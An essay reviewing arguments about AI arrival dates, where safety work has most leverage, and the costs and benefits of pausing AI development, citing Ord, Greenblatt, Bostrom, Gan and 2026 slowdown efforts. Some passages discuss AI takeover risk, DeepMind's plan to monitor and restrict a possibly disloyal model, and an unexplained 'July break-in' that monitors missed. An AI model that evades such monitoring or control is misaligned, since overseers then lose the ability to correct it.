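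He concluded only that neither case was several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, so an unusually good opportunity aimed at one would often be worth more than a typical opportunity aimed at the other. He also suspected that people avoided preparing for early AI because they feared looking silly, which is a bad reason. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, in the other 99% of cases people will look back and think the chance was always close to zero. It is hard to ask somebody to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste afterwards.

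### The calculation in 2026

Cotton-Barratt's "soon" ended in 2035, which is now only nine years away. The comparison is more useful in 2026 with a cut-off of five years. Toby Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the ratio of probabilities is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With the other medians unchanged, the direct model gives 0.25 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.75 and the growth model gives 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. (Ord puts about 10% of his probability more than a century away. Leaving that out, as Cotton-Barratt would have, raises the results to about 4.3 and 0.86.)

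The answers are almost the same as in 2015 because "soon" now covers a much shorter period, which offsets the shorter forecasts. But the other inputs are decade-old guesses made for a twenty-year cut-off. The table gives the values at which each model's answer would change if everything else stayed the same.

| Input | Value used | Direct model switches to later AI if it is | Growth model switches to early AI if it is |
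|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI within five years | 20% | below about 6% | above 25% |
| How well aimed present work is, early AI relative to later | 1.5 | below 0.4 | not used |
| Total work by the deadline, later AI relative to early | 10 | below about 2.7 | not used |
| Past work, later AI relative to early | 3 | not used | above 4 |

The chance of early AI matters most in the growth model, where Ord's 20% is just below the level that would favor preparing for early AI. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI as good as the top experts would arrive before 2028. If that is what "soon" means, their forecast gives a ratio of 1.6 to 5.6 in the growth model and 8 to 28 in the direct model, so both results favor preparing for early AI.

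Present work is probably even better aimed at early AI than it was in 2015, since researchers can now study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. That strengthens the direct model's answer. But it also means that much recent work has been on early AI, which weakens the case for more of it in the growth model. If people have done twice as much work on early AI as on later AI (an invented figure), the growth model gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so work on later AI is worth eight times as much as work on early AI.

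If people do the work, it is still reasonable to guess that total resources will be ten times as large if AI arrives later than if it arrives early. Suppose early AI arrives after two and a half years and later AI after fifteen. If the field stays the same size, six times as much future work will be done before later AI arrives as before early AI does. If the field grows by 20% a year, 25 times as much will be done.

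Alignment work done by AI systems could reverse this result. Suppose that 1,100 people work on alignment each year and that, whenever AI arrives, AI systems do 25,000 researcher-years of useful alignment work just before the deadline. The totals are then 27,750 researcher-years for early AI and 41,500 for later AI, a ratio of only 1.5. The direct model gives 0.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.56, which favours preparing for later AI. An early date has high leverage in this model only because so little work would be done in time, and last-minute AI labour would remove that advantage.

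The formula also overstates the value of work when the deadline is very near. It gives an extra hour more value when people will do less work before the deadline, so an hour spent preparing for AI that arrives next month looks extremely valuable, even though there would be almost nothing useful to do in it. If the remaining steps must be done in sequence and take two years, work aimed at a deadline one year away has no leverage, however few people are doing it. Leverage is probably highest for an arrival date far enough away for people to finish something but too close for many others to join in.

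### Leverage in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also considers how good the future would be if people kept control, which Cotton-Barratt's models leave out. In it, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They set aside how likely each date is and consider only leverage.

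Taylor and MacAskill expect an intelligence explosion in 2027 to happen in a very different world from one in 2035 or 2045. In 2027 one of today's leading American companies would probably reach it first, mostly through better software. AI would then improve very quickly, and governments would have done little to prepare. By 2035 there is a substantial chance that China leads, and by 2045 China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Taylor and MacAskill also expect a later intelligence explosion to be slower. AI can speed up its own progress quickly by writing better software, or more slowly by designing and manufacturing more chips, and they expect it to automate the quick methods first. Slower change would give institutions more warning and more time to use AI systems that people still control.

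They score the future from 0, which is as bad as an AI takeover, to 1, which is the best achievable future. Preventing a takeover is worth more when the future without one scores higher. To estimate the score, they multiply four probabilities, each of which assumes that AI has not taken over and that the earlier conditions in the table have held. Each cell gives Taylor's estimate first, then MacAskill's.

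| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76%; 80.1% | 80%; 86.5% | 75%; 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great-power war | 97%; 98.5% | 96%; 97% | 95%; 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have enough power | 57%; 16% | 65%; 19.5% | 55%; 13.7% |
| Those people avoid being misled and can bargain with others | 50%; 34.5% | 55%; 41.6% | 40%; 40.1% |
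| Value of the future | 0.21; 0.044 | 0.27; 0.068 | 0.14; 0.043 |

Taylor's first row shows where such numbers come from. For 2027 she gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, followed by a 50% chance that a tiny group ends up in control. She gives the United States an 85% chance of the same advantage, followed by a 22% chance of a coup or something similar. The total danger is

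0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.24,

which leaves 76%. By 2035 she thinks the American danger has fallen to 10% because institutions have had longer to prepare, but China's chance of the advantage has risen to 30%. By 2045 it is 50%. The middle date comes out best because it avoids much of the haste of 2027 and some of the Chinese influence that she and MacAskill expect by 2045.

MacAskill's totals are far lower than Taylor's, mainly because he doubts that people with good enough values would have power. Only the ratios matter for comparing dates, though, and those are closer. The future in 2035 is worth 29% more than in 2027 on Taylor's figures and 54% more on his. Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035 should therefore aim at 2027 instead if they could lower it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Compared with 2045, the 2035 future is worth 58%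 more on MacAskill's figures and 93% more on Taylor's. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which would reduce her 93% to about 75%.)

Taylor and MacAskill conclude that work against AI takeover has the most leverage if AI is two to ten years away. Researchers and policymakers who already know the subject should lean towards the early end of that range, because they are among the few who can start at once. Funders should lean towards the late end, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well in two years, whereas ten years would give them time to build organisations and perhaps hire thousands of AI workers.

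For work that makes the future better, such as preventing coups, they favour preparing for AI to arrive more than ten years from now. Such work is wasted if AI takes over, and they think a takeover is less likely when AI arrives late. They are less sure that a later arrival makes the work easier. In twenty years people should understand the problems better, but those who worry about these problems may have lost their influence over the leading AI projects, especially if governments run the projects.

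Taylor and MacAskill admit that many of these numbers are guesses. They started out expecting later futures to be better, and wrote that they could easily have ranked the short timeline first if they had made the estimates on another day. They consider the general point about the value of the future more important than the figures. A reader who thinks they rate a Chinese-led future too low, or who cares only about avoiding a takeover, can reasonably ignore the table. The early dates then look better for work on preventing takeover.

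The analysis leaves out probabilities, so it is not enough to choose a date. Suppose someone gives the 2027 case a 10% chance and the 2035 case a 40% chance. To justify aiming at 2027, they would have to lower the risk 5 to 6 times as much in that case as in the 2035 case. They could therefore accept the whole table and still spend most of their time preparing for the 2030s.

### Ord's case for slow projects

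In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord argues that because experts disagree so widely, people should plan for the whole range of credible dates instead of deciding who is right. He warns that politicians may treat the uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and does nothing because the experts also think it might not. Waiting for the experts to agree would be no better, because they probably won't agree until the AI is almost here, when only the crudest responses will still be possible.

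He therefore wants governments, academics and charities to do more to prepare for early AI. But he thinks people who already specialise in AI safety may have overcorrected, by planning as if AI will arrive early instead of just guarding against the possibility. Cotton-Barratt had the opposite worry in 2015, when far fewer people took early dates seriously.

A later arrival also leaves time for changes that a plan made today could easily miss. Ord suggests that by 2035 a financial crash may have removed today's leading AI companies, and American export controls may have pushed China into building its own strong chip industry. Double-digit unemployment might make voters demand regulation that no politician would propose now. Plans tailored to the current president or the leading company would then be of little use, while some that look hopeless today could succeed. People who had told everyone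 that AI would arrive in 2028 might have lost their credibility.

His main example is writing a book, which takes about five years, including finding a publisher and waiting for readers to act on it. He once thought AI was too close for him to write another. But a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving within five years would reduce the book's expected value by only 20%, which would rarely change anyone's mind about which project was best. He had also hesitated for this reason before writing *The Precipice*, his earlier book on threats to humanity's survival, and was glad he went ahead.

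The same reasoning applies to founding an organisation, finishing a doctorate or rising through a government department. Ord accepts that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which gives direct work an extra advantage. Allowing for both effects, he guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would remain the best about half the time. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), a later interview, summarises his view that a five-year project might lose between 20% and 50% of its expected value, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise achieve ten or a hundred times as much as the alternative.

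People also dislike the thought of spending four years on something that AI suddenly makes pointless. Ord thinks they give that feeling too much weight, since a good decision can turn out badly. Cotton-Barratt described the same fear of looking foolish, but in 2026 it puts people off slow projects.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with much of Ord's essay but replied that most people should still focus on early dates. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. On that forecast, Ord's book would keep only about half its value.

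Greenblatt gave several reasons why preparing for early dates has more leverage, besides the shortage of people working on them. It is easier to plan for a world that has changed little. He expects early AI to be riskier, and he thinks most work achieves more where the risk is higher. People also think more clearly about concrete situations than about distant ones. He expects work for early dates to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, while work for late dates is less likely to help if AI comes early.

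A simple example shows how much these reasons matter. Suppose a quick project achieves 5 units of good if AI arrives within five years and 1 unit if it arrives later, while a book achieves nothing in the early case and b units in the later one. (These units are invented.) On Ord's forecast, which gives early AI a 20% chance, the quick project is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, so the book is better if b is more than 1.8/0.8, or 2.25. On Greenblatt's, which gives it a 50% chance, the quick project is worth 3 and b must be more than 6. If the quick project achieved only 1 unit in both cases, b would have to be more than 1.25 on Ord's forecast and 2 on Greenblatt's.

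How much more good a slow project would do than a quick one matters about as much to this choice as the difference between the two forecasts. A slow project that would do ten times as much good passes the test on either forecast, but one that would do four times as much passes only on Ord's. Ord's argument is strongest for people with a rare opportunity, and Greenblatt's is stronger for the many people whose slow project would be only a few times better than a quick one. However, people starting an organisation or a book don't know which of these groups they are in.

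Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that a large share of the work should go into making the future better. Taylor and MacAskill conclude that this work may have more leverage if AI arrives late. Greenblatt is very uncertain, but doesn't accept their conclusion or the claim about how people should divide their work.

Other readers doubted that focusing on early dates does little harm if AI comes late. One pointed out that Anthropic and other companies justify building powerful AI in a similar way. They argue that it may come soon, so careful people should lead its development, and then they push that development forward. Another answered that Greenblatt's advice wasn't meant for those companies' employees, who couldn't change the companies' course anyway. The objection is a fair criticism of the companies' reasoning, but it hardly applies to someone who spends the next two years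 testing whether existing models lie.

One commenter disputed Ord's claim that specialists already do enough about early AI. The commenter argued that researchers who study problems other than alignment almost never explain how anybody would solve those problems if AI arrived in a few years. People doing research that takes a decade are betting on late AI, whether or not they say so. The commenter thought that too many people were trying to solve alignment and too few were trying to delay AI.

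### Dividing the work between dates

No one person can prepare well for every arrival date, so Ord wants people to specialise, rather than all prepare for the same date, so that the field as a whole can cover them. 80,000 Hours reports that he wants people who can achieve something now to keep doing it, while people with a good chance of gaining influence over the next ten years shouldn't give that up just because AI might come first.

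Cotton-Barratt's formula supports preparing for both early and later AI, because each person who moves to one problem makes the next person slightly less useful there. With Ord's forecast and the 2015 medians, one more person is equally useful on either problem when later AI will receive 2.7 times as much work in total. Suppose later AI will get 20,000 researcher-years whatever anybody does now. The next person is then more useful preparing for early AI until it has 7,500 researcher-years, and more useful preparing for later AI after that. Early AI would then get about 27% of all the work, but a sensible share for people working today is larger, because much of the later work will come from people who haven't joined the field yet.

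The choice of projects also depends on the arrival date. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI comes within a couple of years. According to Forethought, outreach to school and university students is worth much less if AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045. The same is true of backing candidates for junior political offices, because they need years to reach important ones. Building up AI safety research in China also takes a long time, and China is more likely to matter if AI arrives late.

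Ord gave Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours an example of a policy whose value depends almost entirely on when AI arrives. If AI is two years away, there is no point in Europe trying to build an alternative to the American systems. If it is ten years away, a European or international alternative could be the most important thing to work on. He also worries that companies will give up their principles to please whoever is in power now, or that safety groups will do the same to please the leading companies. They would get little in return if someone else is in charge when AI arrives.

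Some preparation is useful for almost any arrival date. Independent organisations that can test AI systems and government statistics that show how AI is changing the economy would both help, whether the date is 2027 or 2040. Such measures are a good choice for someone who is unsure of the date and has no special opportunity.

Google DeepMind designed its technical safety plan without assuming a particular arrival date for powerful AI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call it an "anytime" approach, meaning that the company should be able to put the safeguards in place quickly whenever it needs them. They were very unsure of the date but thought 2030 was plausible. They knew of methods that might give stronger theoretical guarantees but couldn't tell whether those would be ready in time, so they mostly chose rougher methods that fit the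 way developers already train models.

The plan has two lines of defence. DeepMind first tries to train a model that doesn't pursue bad goals, using AI to help people judge answers they couldn't judge alone. In case that fails, the company treats the model as it would an employee who might be disloyal, by limiting its access and monitoring what it does. The second defence can prevent serious harm without solving alignment, which makes it especially useful if AI comes early. But Shah and colleagues point out that this defence can't make a misaligned model do its best when asked to help align the next one.

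Shah and colleagues put off several problems so that they can have something ready early. Their plan covers AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but leaves the new dangers of superintelligence for later. It also leaves out the possibility that a model's goals will change as it learns while in use. They argue that safeguards are much easier to design once people know how an ability will arise, which is Ord's point about nearsightedness. They expect to see each danger coming because AI has not usually improved in sudden jumps. This can hold even if progress is fast, but only if safety research speeds up along with everything else.

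An anytime approach also requires someone to decide in advance when the company must switch on each safeguard. OpenAI had suitable monitors before the July break-in but wasn't running them on those tests.

The plan is also less suited to late arrival dates than the word "anytime" suggests. It assumes that companies will keep improving AI through more computing power, more data and better ways of learning from them, but Shah and colleagues give evidence for this only up to 2030. If this kind of progress stalls, much of the plan becomes less relevant, but the danger is also less urgent. If a different kind of AI replaces today's, they say they would have to rethink the approach fundamentally. Such a change is quite possible by 2045, so some people should work on methods that don't depend on how developers train models now.

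## Gaining time by slowing AI development

People have some control over how much lead time they get. If alignment research needs ten years and powerful AI is five years away, they can try to speed up the research or slow down AI development.

### What a delay buys and what it costs

The main benefit of slowing AI development is more time for safety research. Legislators, courts and employers also get longer to adapt. Anthropic gave both reasons in June 2026 for wanting the world to have the option to slow or pause, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026).

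One drawback of slowing AI development is that people will die waiting for medicines that a successful AI might have invented. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Another drawback is that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might happen before such an AI is built. People would also spend longer living with existing AI systems, which may be dangerous.

A careful developer who slows down may also be overtaken by a careless one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) puts China four to eight months behind the United States. But much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, so an American slowdown would slow China too. The group estimates China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. It also points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies,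 so if they raced ahead, China might soon get the results anyway.

Unused computing power is a less obvious drawback of a pause. If companies keep buying chips during the pause, they can advance much faster when it ends. The economist Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a model for calculating how much faster. In the model, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming the top human experts. Computing power doubles every six months, and research speed grows with its square root, so more chips alone double research speed every year.

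Suppose a company stops all this research for the first twelve months and then resumes with its usual share of its chips. It still has the same amount of research to do. If it finishes T months after the start, then

2^(T/12) − 2^(12/12) = 2^(18/12) − 2^0,

which gives T = 23.2. The twelve-month pause has delayed the result by only about five months. It has also squeezed 18 months of progress into 11, which leaves people less time to react to each new model.

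Gan avoids this by limiting the company's research after the pause. Because computing power quadruples in a year, a company that used half its chips for this research could follow the original schedule a year late using only an eighth of its chips. It could use the rest for safety research or for customers. The pause then adds a full twelve months only if somebody enforces the limit once the pause ends.

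### When to stop waiting

Suppose that launching a superintelligence at time t ends in catastrophe with probability r(t), and that safety research lowers r over time. Suppose also that people lose a fraction m of what they hope to save in every year they wait. The expected value of launching at time t is then proportional to

V(t) = e^(−mt) · (1 − r(t)).

Its rate of change is

V′(t) = e^(−mt) · [−r′(t) − m(1 − r(t))].

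Waiting is worthwhile as long as this is positive, which means as long as

yearly fall in r > m(1 − r).

The right-hand side contains 1 − r because a delay costs people the benefits of AI only if the launch would have succeeded.

If the loss is the death of people now alive, m is about 0.8% a year, since 62 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, and so an 80% chance of avoiding it, waiting is worthwhile while the risk falls by more than 0.8% × 80%, or 0.64 percentage points a year. This assumes a successful AI would have saved everyone who died that year. If it would have saved only half of them, the threshold is 0.32 points.

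Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would count other existential risks instead of ordinary deaths. If those risks total 0.1% a year, the threshold is 0.08 points. Someone who counts ordinary deaths would require safety research to make eight times as much progress each year to justify waiting, so the two could disagree about whether to wait even if they agreed about everything AI will do.

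In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) traces this kind of rule to a 2021 model by Binder. Bostrom uses a higher value for m, 1/40 or 2.5%, because he assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live and the same chance of dying each year. The table applies the simple rule to all three values of m, assuming that the risk starts at 20% and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

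| What counts as a loss | m | Waiting pays while a 20% risk falls each year by more than | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, on Bostrom's assumption | 2.5% | 2 points | 5 months | 19% |
| Deaths, at the present rate | 0.8% | 0.64 points | 10 years | 7% |
| Other existential catastrophes | 0.1% | 0.08 points | 29 years | 0.9% |

The first two rows both count deaths, but their recommended delays are five months and ten years. Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is a fair average over the lifetimes of people now alive, but most of them are young, and only about 0.8% will die in the next year. His assumption therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three. For a long delay, 0.8% is too low, because the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged.

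### Bostrom's case for a short pause

Bostrom spent much of his career arguing that human extinction would be uniquely bad because of all the people who would never be born. In the 2026 paper he takes a "person-affecting" view instead and counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Such a patient can reasonably accept the risk, and everyone now alive will die eventually without some medical breakthrough.

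He first compares launching immediately with never launching. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give people about 1,400 more years on average instead of 40. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. The gain in lifespan drives this result. If AI would add only 20 years, making the average 60, the highest acceptable risk is 33%.

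Waiting for safer AI is usually better than either of these. The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times for different starting risks and rates of safety progress, where the rate is the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year.

| Safety progress | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% a year | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
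| 10% a year | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% a year | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

For a 20% risk and 10% progress, he gets eight months rather than the simple rule's five because he also counts the years people live before the launch. Very slow progress is a reason to launch at once, since waiting achieves little, and with very fast progress a short wait is enough. The longest waits come in between, when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly.

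These results are sensitive to how much people value the distant future. With no safety progress and a 50% risk, the best choice changes from launching now to never launching if people value each year of life 3% less than the year before.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research progresses at a constant rate. He expects it to go fastest just after AGI exists but before its developers release it widely, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work. In his main example, researchers reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk is 50% when AGI first exists, the best pause is 1.3 years.

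*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates the best pause for 56 combinations of risk and progress. In 12 of them, the best choice is not to pause. In 32 of the other 44, the pause ends exactly when one of the paper's assumed periods of faster progress ends, after 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. So the finding that the best pause often lasts months or a few years mostly reflects a guess about how long the fast progress will last. If the paper had assumed that it would last five years, the best pause would often be about five years.

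Bostrom also argues that if people could choose when AGI arrives, it would often be best to reach it sooner and then pause, because safety research goes faster once AGI exists. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Regular safety tests would work better than any fixed launch date, because developers could launch early if a system kept passing and wait longer if it failed.

Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and then pause depends on someone being able to stop near the end. He says it is unclear which company is ahead, and that its lead is a few months. If every company hurries, none may have a long enough lead to pause for 1.3 years when it reaches AGI. A company that hurried but didn't pause would make things worse.

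He is also wary of pauses that governments run badly. If a pause came too early and nothing bad happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Research could move to military projects or to less cooperative countries, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a dangerous amount of surveillance and control. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, so they are reasons to design a pause carefully but don't show that pausing would do more harm than good.

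### Objections to counting only people now alive

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. Many people care whether humanity survives them, and few would accept a high risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Haggstrom also thinks nobody should launch a superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent. The surgery comparison makes this omission more serious, since doctors ask patients before they operate.

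In the online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit similarly complained that a social planner, rather than the patient, seems to decide on the operation. Bostrom replied that he was analysing one part of a more complicated moral view, and that he wouldn't endorse this part on its own. He thought concern for children favours a longer wait and concern for elderly parents a shorter one, so the two might roughly cancel out. His reply answers the point about families, but not the one about people who want humanity to continue.

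Another critic, Oliver Habryka, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, which would probably have led to extinction long ago. In a footnote, Bostrom also allows x to mean the share of humanity that dies rather than the chance that everyone does. Hardly anyone would agree to a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years, but it would then count as worthwhile, because 0.03 × 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40.

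Other commenters pointed out that some outcomes could be worse than death. An AI that obeyed a few powerful people might let them keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and Bostrom's calculation gives no extra weight to that. Superintelligence is also not the only possible way to save people alive now. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing people so that later doctors can revive them, would make a longer wait better.

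The paper is therefore most useful to readers who already care mainly about living people's lifespans. Its point about when to pause is useful to others too, because a person who cares only about humanity's survival should also prefer to pause when researchers can learn most.

### Delay and the other ways humanity could end

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, considers only whether humanity loses its future. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. At that rate, the risk would take about 50 years to disappear.

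McAleese compares this with estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Each year of waiting adds only about 0.003 percentage points to the chance that an asteroid, a nuclear war, climate change or a natural pandemic ends humanity's future. A year's delay therefore removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds. If those were the only other dangers, he thinks people could wait a thousand years without much harm.

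New technologies are a much greater danger. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of ending humanity's future this century, and gives two other groups of technological and man-made risks chances of 1 in 30 and 1 in 50. Together they come to about 8%, or nearly 0.1% a year. With a 50% risk from AI, the stopping rule gives a threshold of about 0.05 points a year. McAleese's figure of one point is still about twenty times as high.

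His own conclusion is more cautious, because dangerous technologies don't arrive at a steady rate. If somebody is about to invent a weapon that almost anyone could use to cause a catastrophe, and an aligned superintelligence could stop them, launching the AI first may be safer. He would prefer to slow down all dangerous technologies together while speeding up the research that makes them safe. He also worries that cheaper chips would eventually let many small groups build a superintelligence, including groups that can't afford a safety team.

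The one point a year is a guess, and it doesn't depend on how many people do the research or how good they are. But even a tenth of that would exceed the threshold, so the case for some delay is strong for somebody who cares mainly about humanity's survival. It is harder to say whether anyone can bring about a delay.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI if that became necessary. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement. A week later Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, backed it in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*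 (2026).

Company leaders had a reason to ask for government help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no company can slow down alone without its rivals moving ahead. Even so, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further on 12 September and called for AI development to slow down. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Gan cites Amodei's view that slowing down could give researchers another year or two for safety work.

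Six days later a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement with one another by publicly supporting a slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Antitrust law is meant to stop companies from agreeing to sell less or to improve their products more slowly, so the companies face legal risk even if this suit fails. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

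Calls for a slowdown have had little visible effect on the pace of research. METR found that Anthropic's pace was roughly double its earlier rate in the weeks around Amodei's appeal. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) points to other forces still pushing AI forward.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave something up by shelving the model, and the decision shows that a failed safety test can stop a release. But OpenAI released the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the public waited about a month longer for a better model, and OpenAI's researchers could carry on working in the meantime.

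### How much time each measure could add

| Measure | Time it could plausibly add | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| One company shelves one model | weeks | its own research and its rivals' continue |
| The leading company pauses alone | a few months | the next company catches up |
| The United States slows all its companies | up to about a year | China catches up |
| The United States and China agree to slow down | years, perhaps decades | cheating, or a collapse of the agreement |

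A pause by the leading company needs no new law, and Bostrom finds it relatively attractive because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. An agreement among all the American companies would last longer, but it needs legal protection or a government order. The White House Accord, signed in September, doesn't require anyone to slow down.

The AI Futures Project suggests several ways the American government could slow AI development. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers. The government could instead require them to use at least 70% of it for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable. Inspectors can't easily distinguish safety research from other research, but a company gains little from passing off work on capabilities as safety research if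 its rivals can read the results. The government could also let companies use an AI model in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.

Finally, outside assessors could estimate how much existential risk each company creates, and the government could set a limit, such as 1% a month. Three companies at that limit would together create a 40% chance of catastrophe within 17 months. The AI Futures Project accepts this much risk because, in its example, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and 40% is the lowest risk America could achieve while staying ahead of China.

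Gan asks whether the government could hold risk to a limit of close to 1% a month while delaying AI by no more than twelve months. In his example, the most advanced model would pose about 57 times the permitted risk without extra protection, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. If a company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take about three months, for a total of about 17. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so with the permitted delay the company has at most 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the risk limit and the limit on delay.

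Gan finds a plan that works if the research is at least about a fifth more productive than that minimum. The company does only safety research for a year, then develops the AI on its original schedule, starting a year late. At that level of productivity, the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. But nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, and Gan takes the main figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements. If the research is half as productive as he assumes, a one-year delay is too short to meet the limit.

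An agreement between the US and China could add far more time. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, describes the two governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that they are "not exactly de-growthers", and that people have to avoid the risks of AI to enjoy its benefits.

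Over ten years, inspectors could learn their job and some slow research could finish, but a huge stock of chips could also build up. The group calls this stock "dry tinder" because a collapse of the agreement could set off very fast progress. It proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's computing power if the agreement collapses. This would require reliable inspection and a level of trust, or of mutual fear, that would take time to establish.

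Governments can prepare before they decide whether to slow AI down. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* says the risks of automated AI research are poorly understood, but still supports some preparation, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to badly reasoned bans. The AI Futures Project wants the government to test a requirement that companies use 5–20% of their computing power for safety research, and to arrange access for auditors now. Its members agree that strict limits should begin when AI can fully automate coding, but disagree about whether to impose them sooner. Waiting saves the slowdown for when it is most valuable, but AI may reach that point before people agree that it has.

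A delay of a given length helps more when AI is closer. Suppose that 1,000 people are working on alignment, and that solving it takes between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, the same invented limits as before. A one-year delay then raises their chance of success by 7.5 percentage points if AI is one year away, but by only 0.9 points if it is twelve years away. Both gains justify the wait at the present death rate, but only the larger one does at the 2.5% a year that Bostrom assumes.

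## What work done decades ahead has achieved

The extra years gained by slowing AI development help only if people can do useful work that far ahead. For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa spent 10–20 hours looking outside AI for cases where someone did useful work on a severe and complicated danger decades early, with little support from other scientists and few chances to learn from mistakes. He found no clear example.

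### How often people act decades ahead

Korzekwa followed up 20 leads and scored 19 of them from 0 to 10. His seven criteria included how many years ahead people acted, how new the danger was, and how little feedback they got. A high score means a case resembles early work on AI risk, whether or not the work succeeded. The average was 5.6. The physicist Leó Szilárd, whom AI Impacts already considered the best example, got 7.24 for his efforts to control nuclear weapons, and none of the new cases scored higher.

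Korzekwa thought six cases deserved more study, although he describes only five. The five are Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, encryption that can withstand quantum computers, preparations for solar storms, and efforts to save the Cavendish banana from a fungus.

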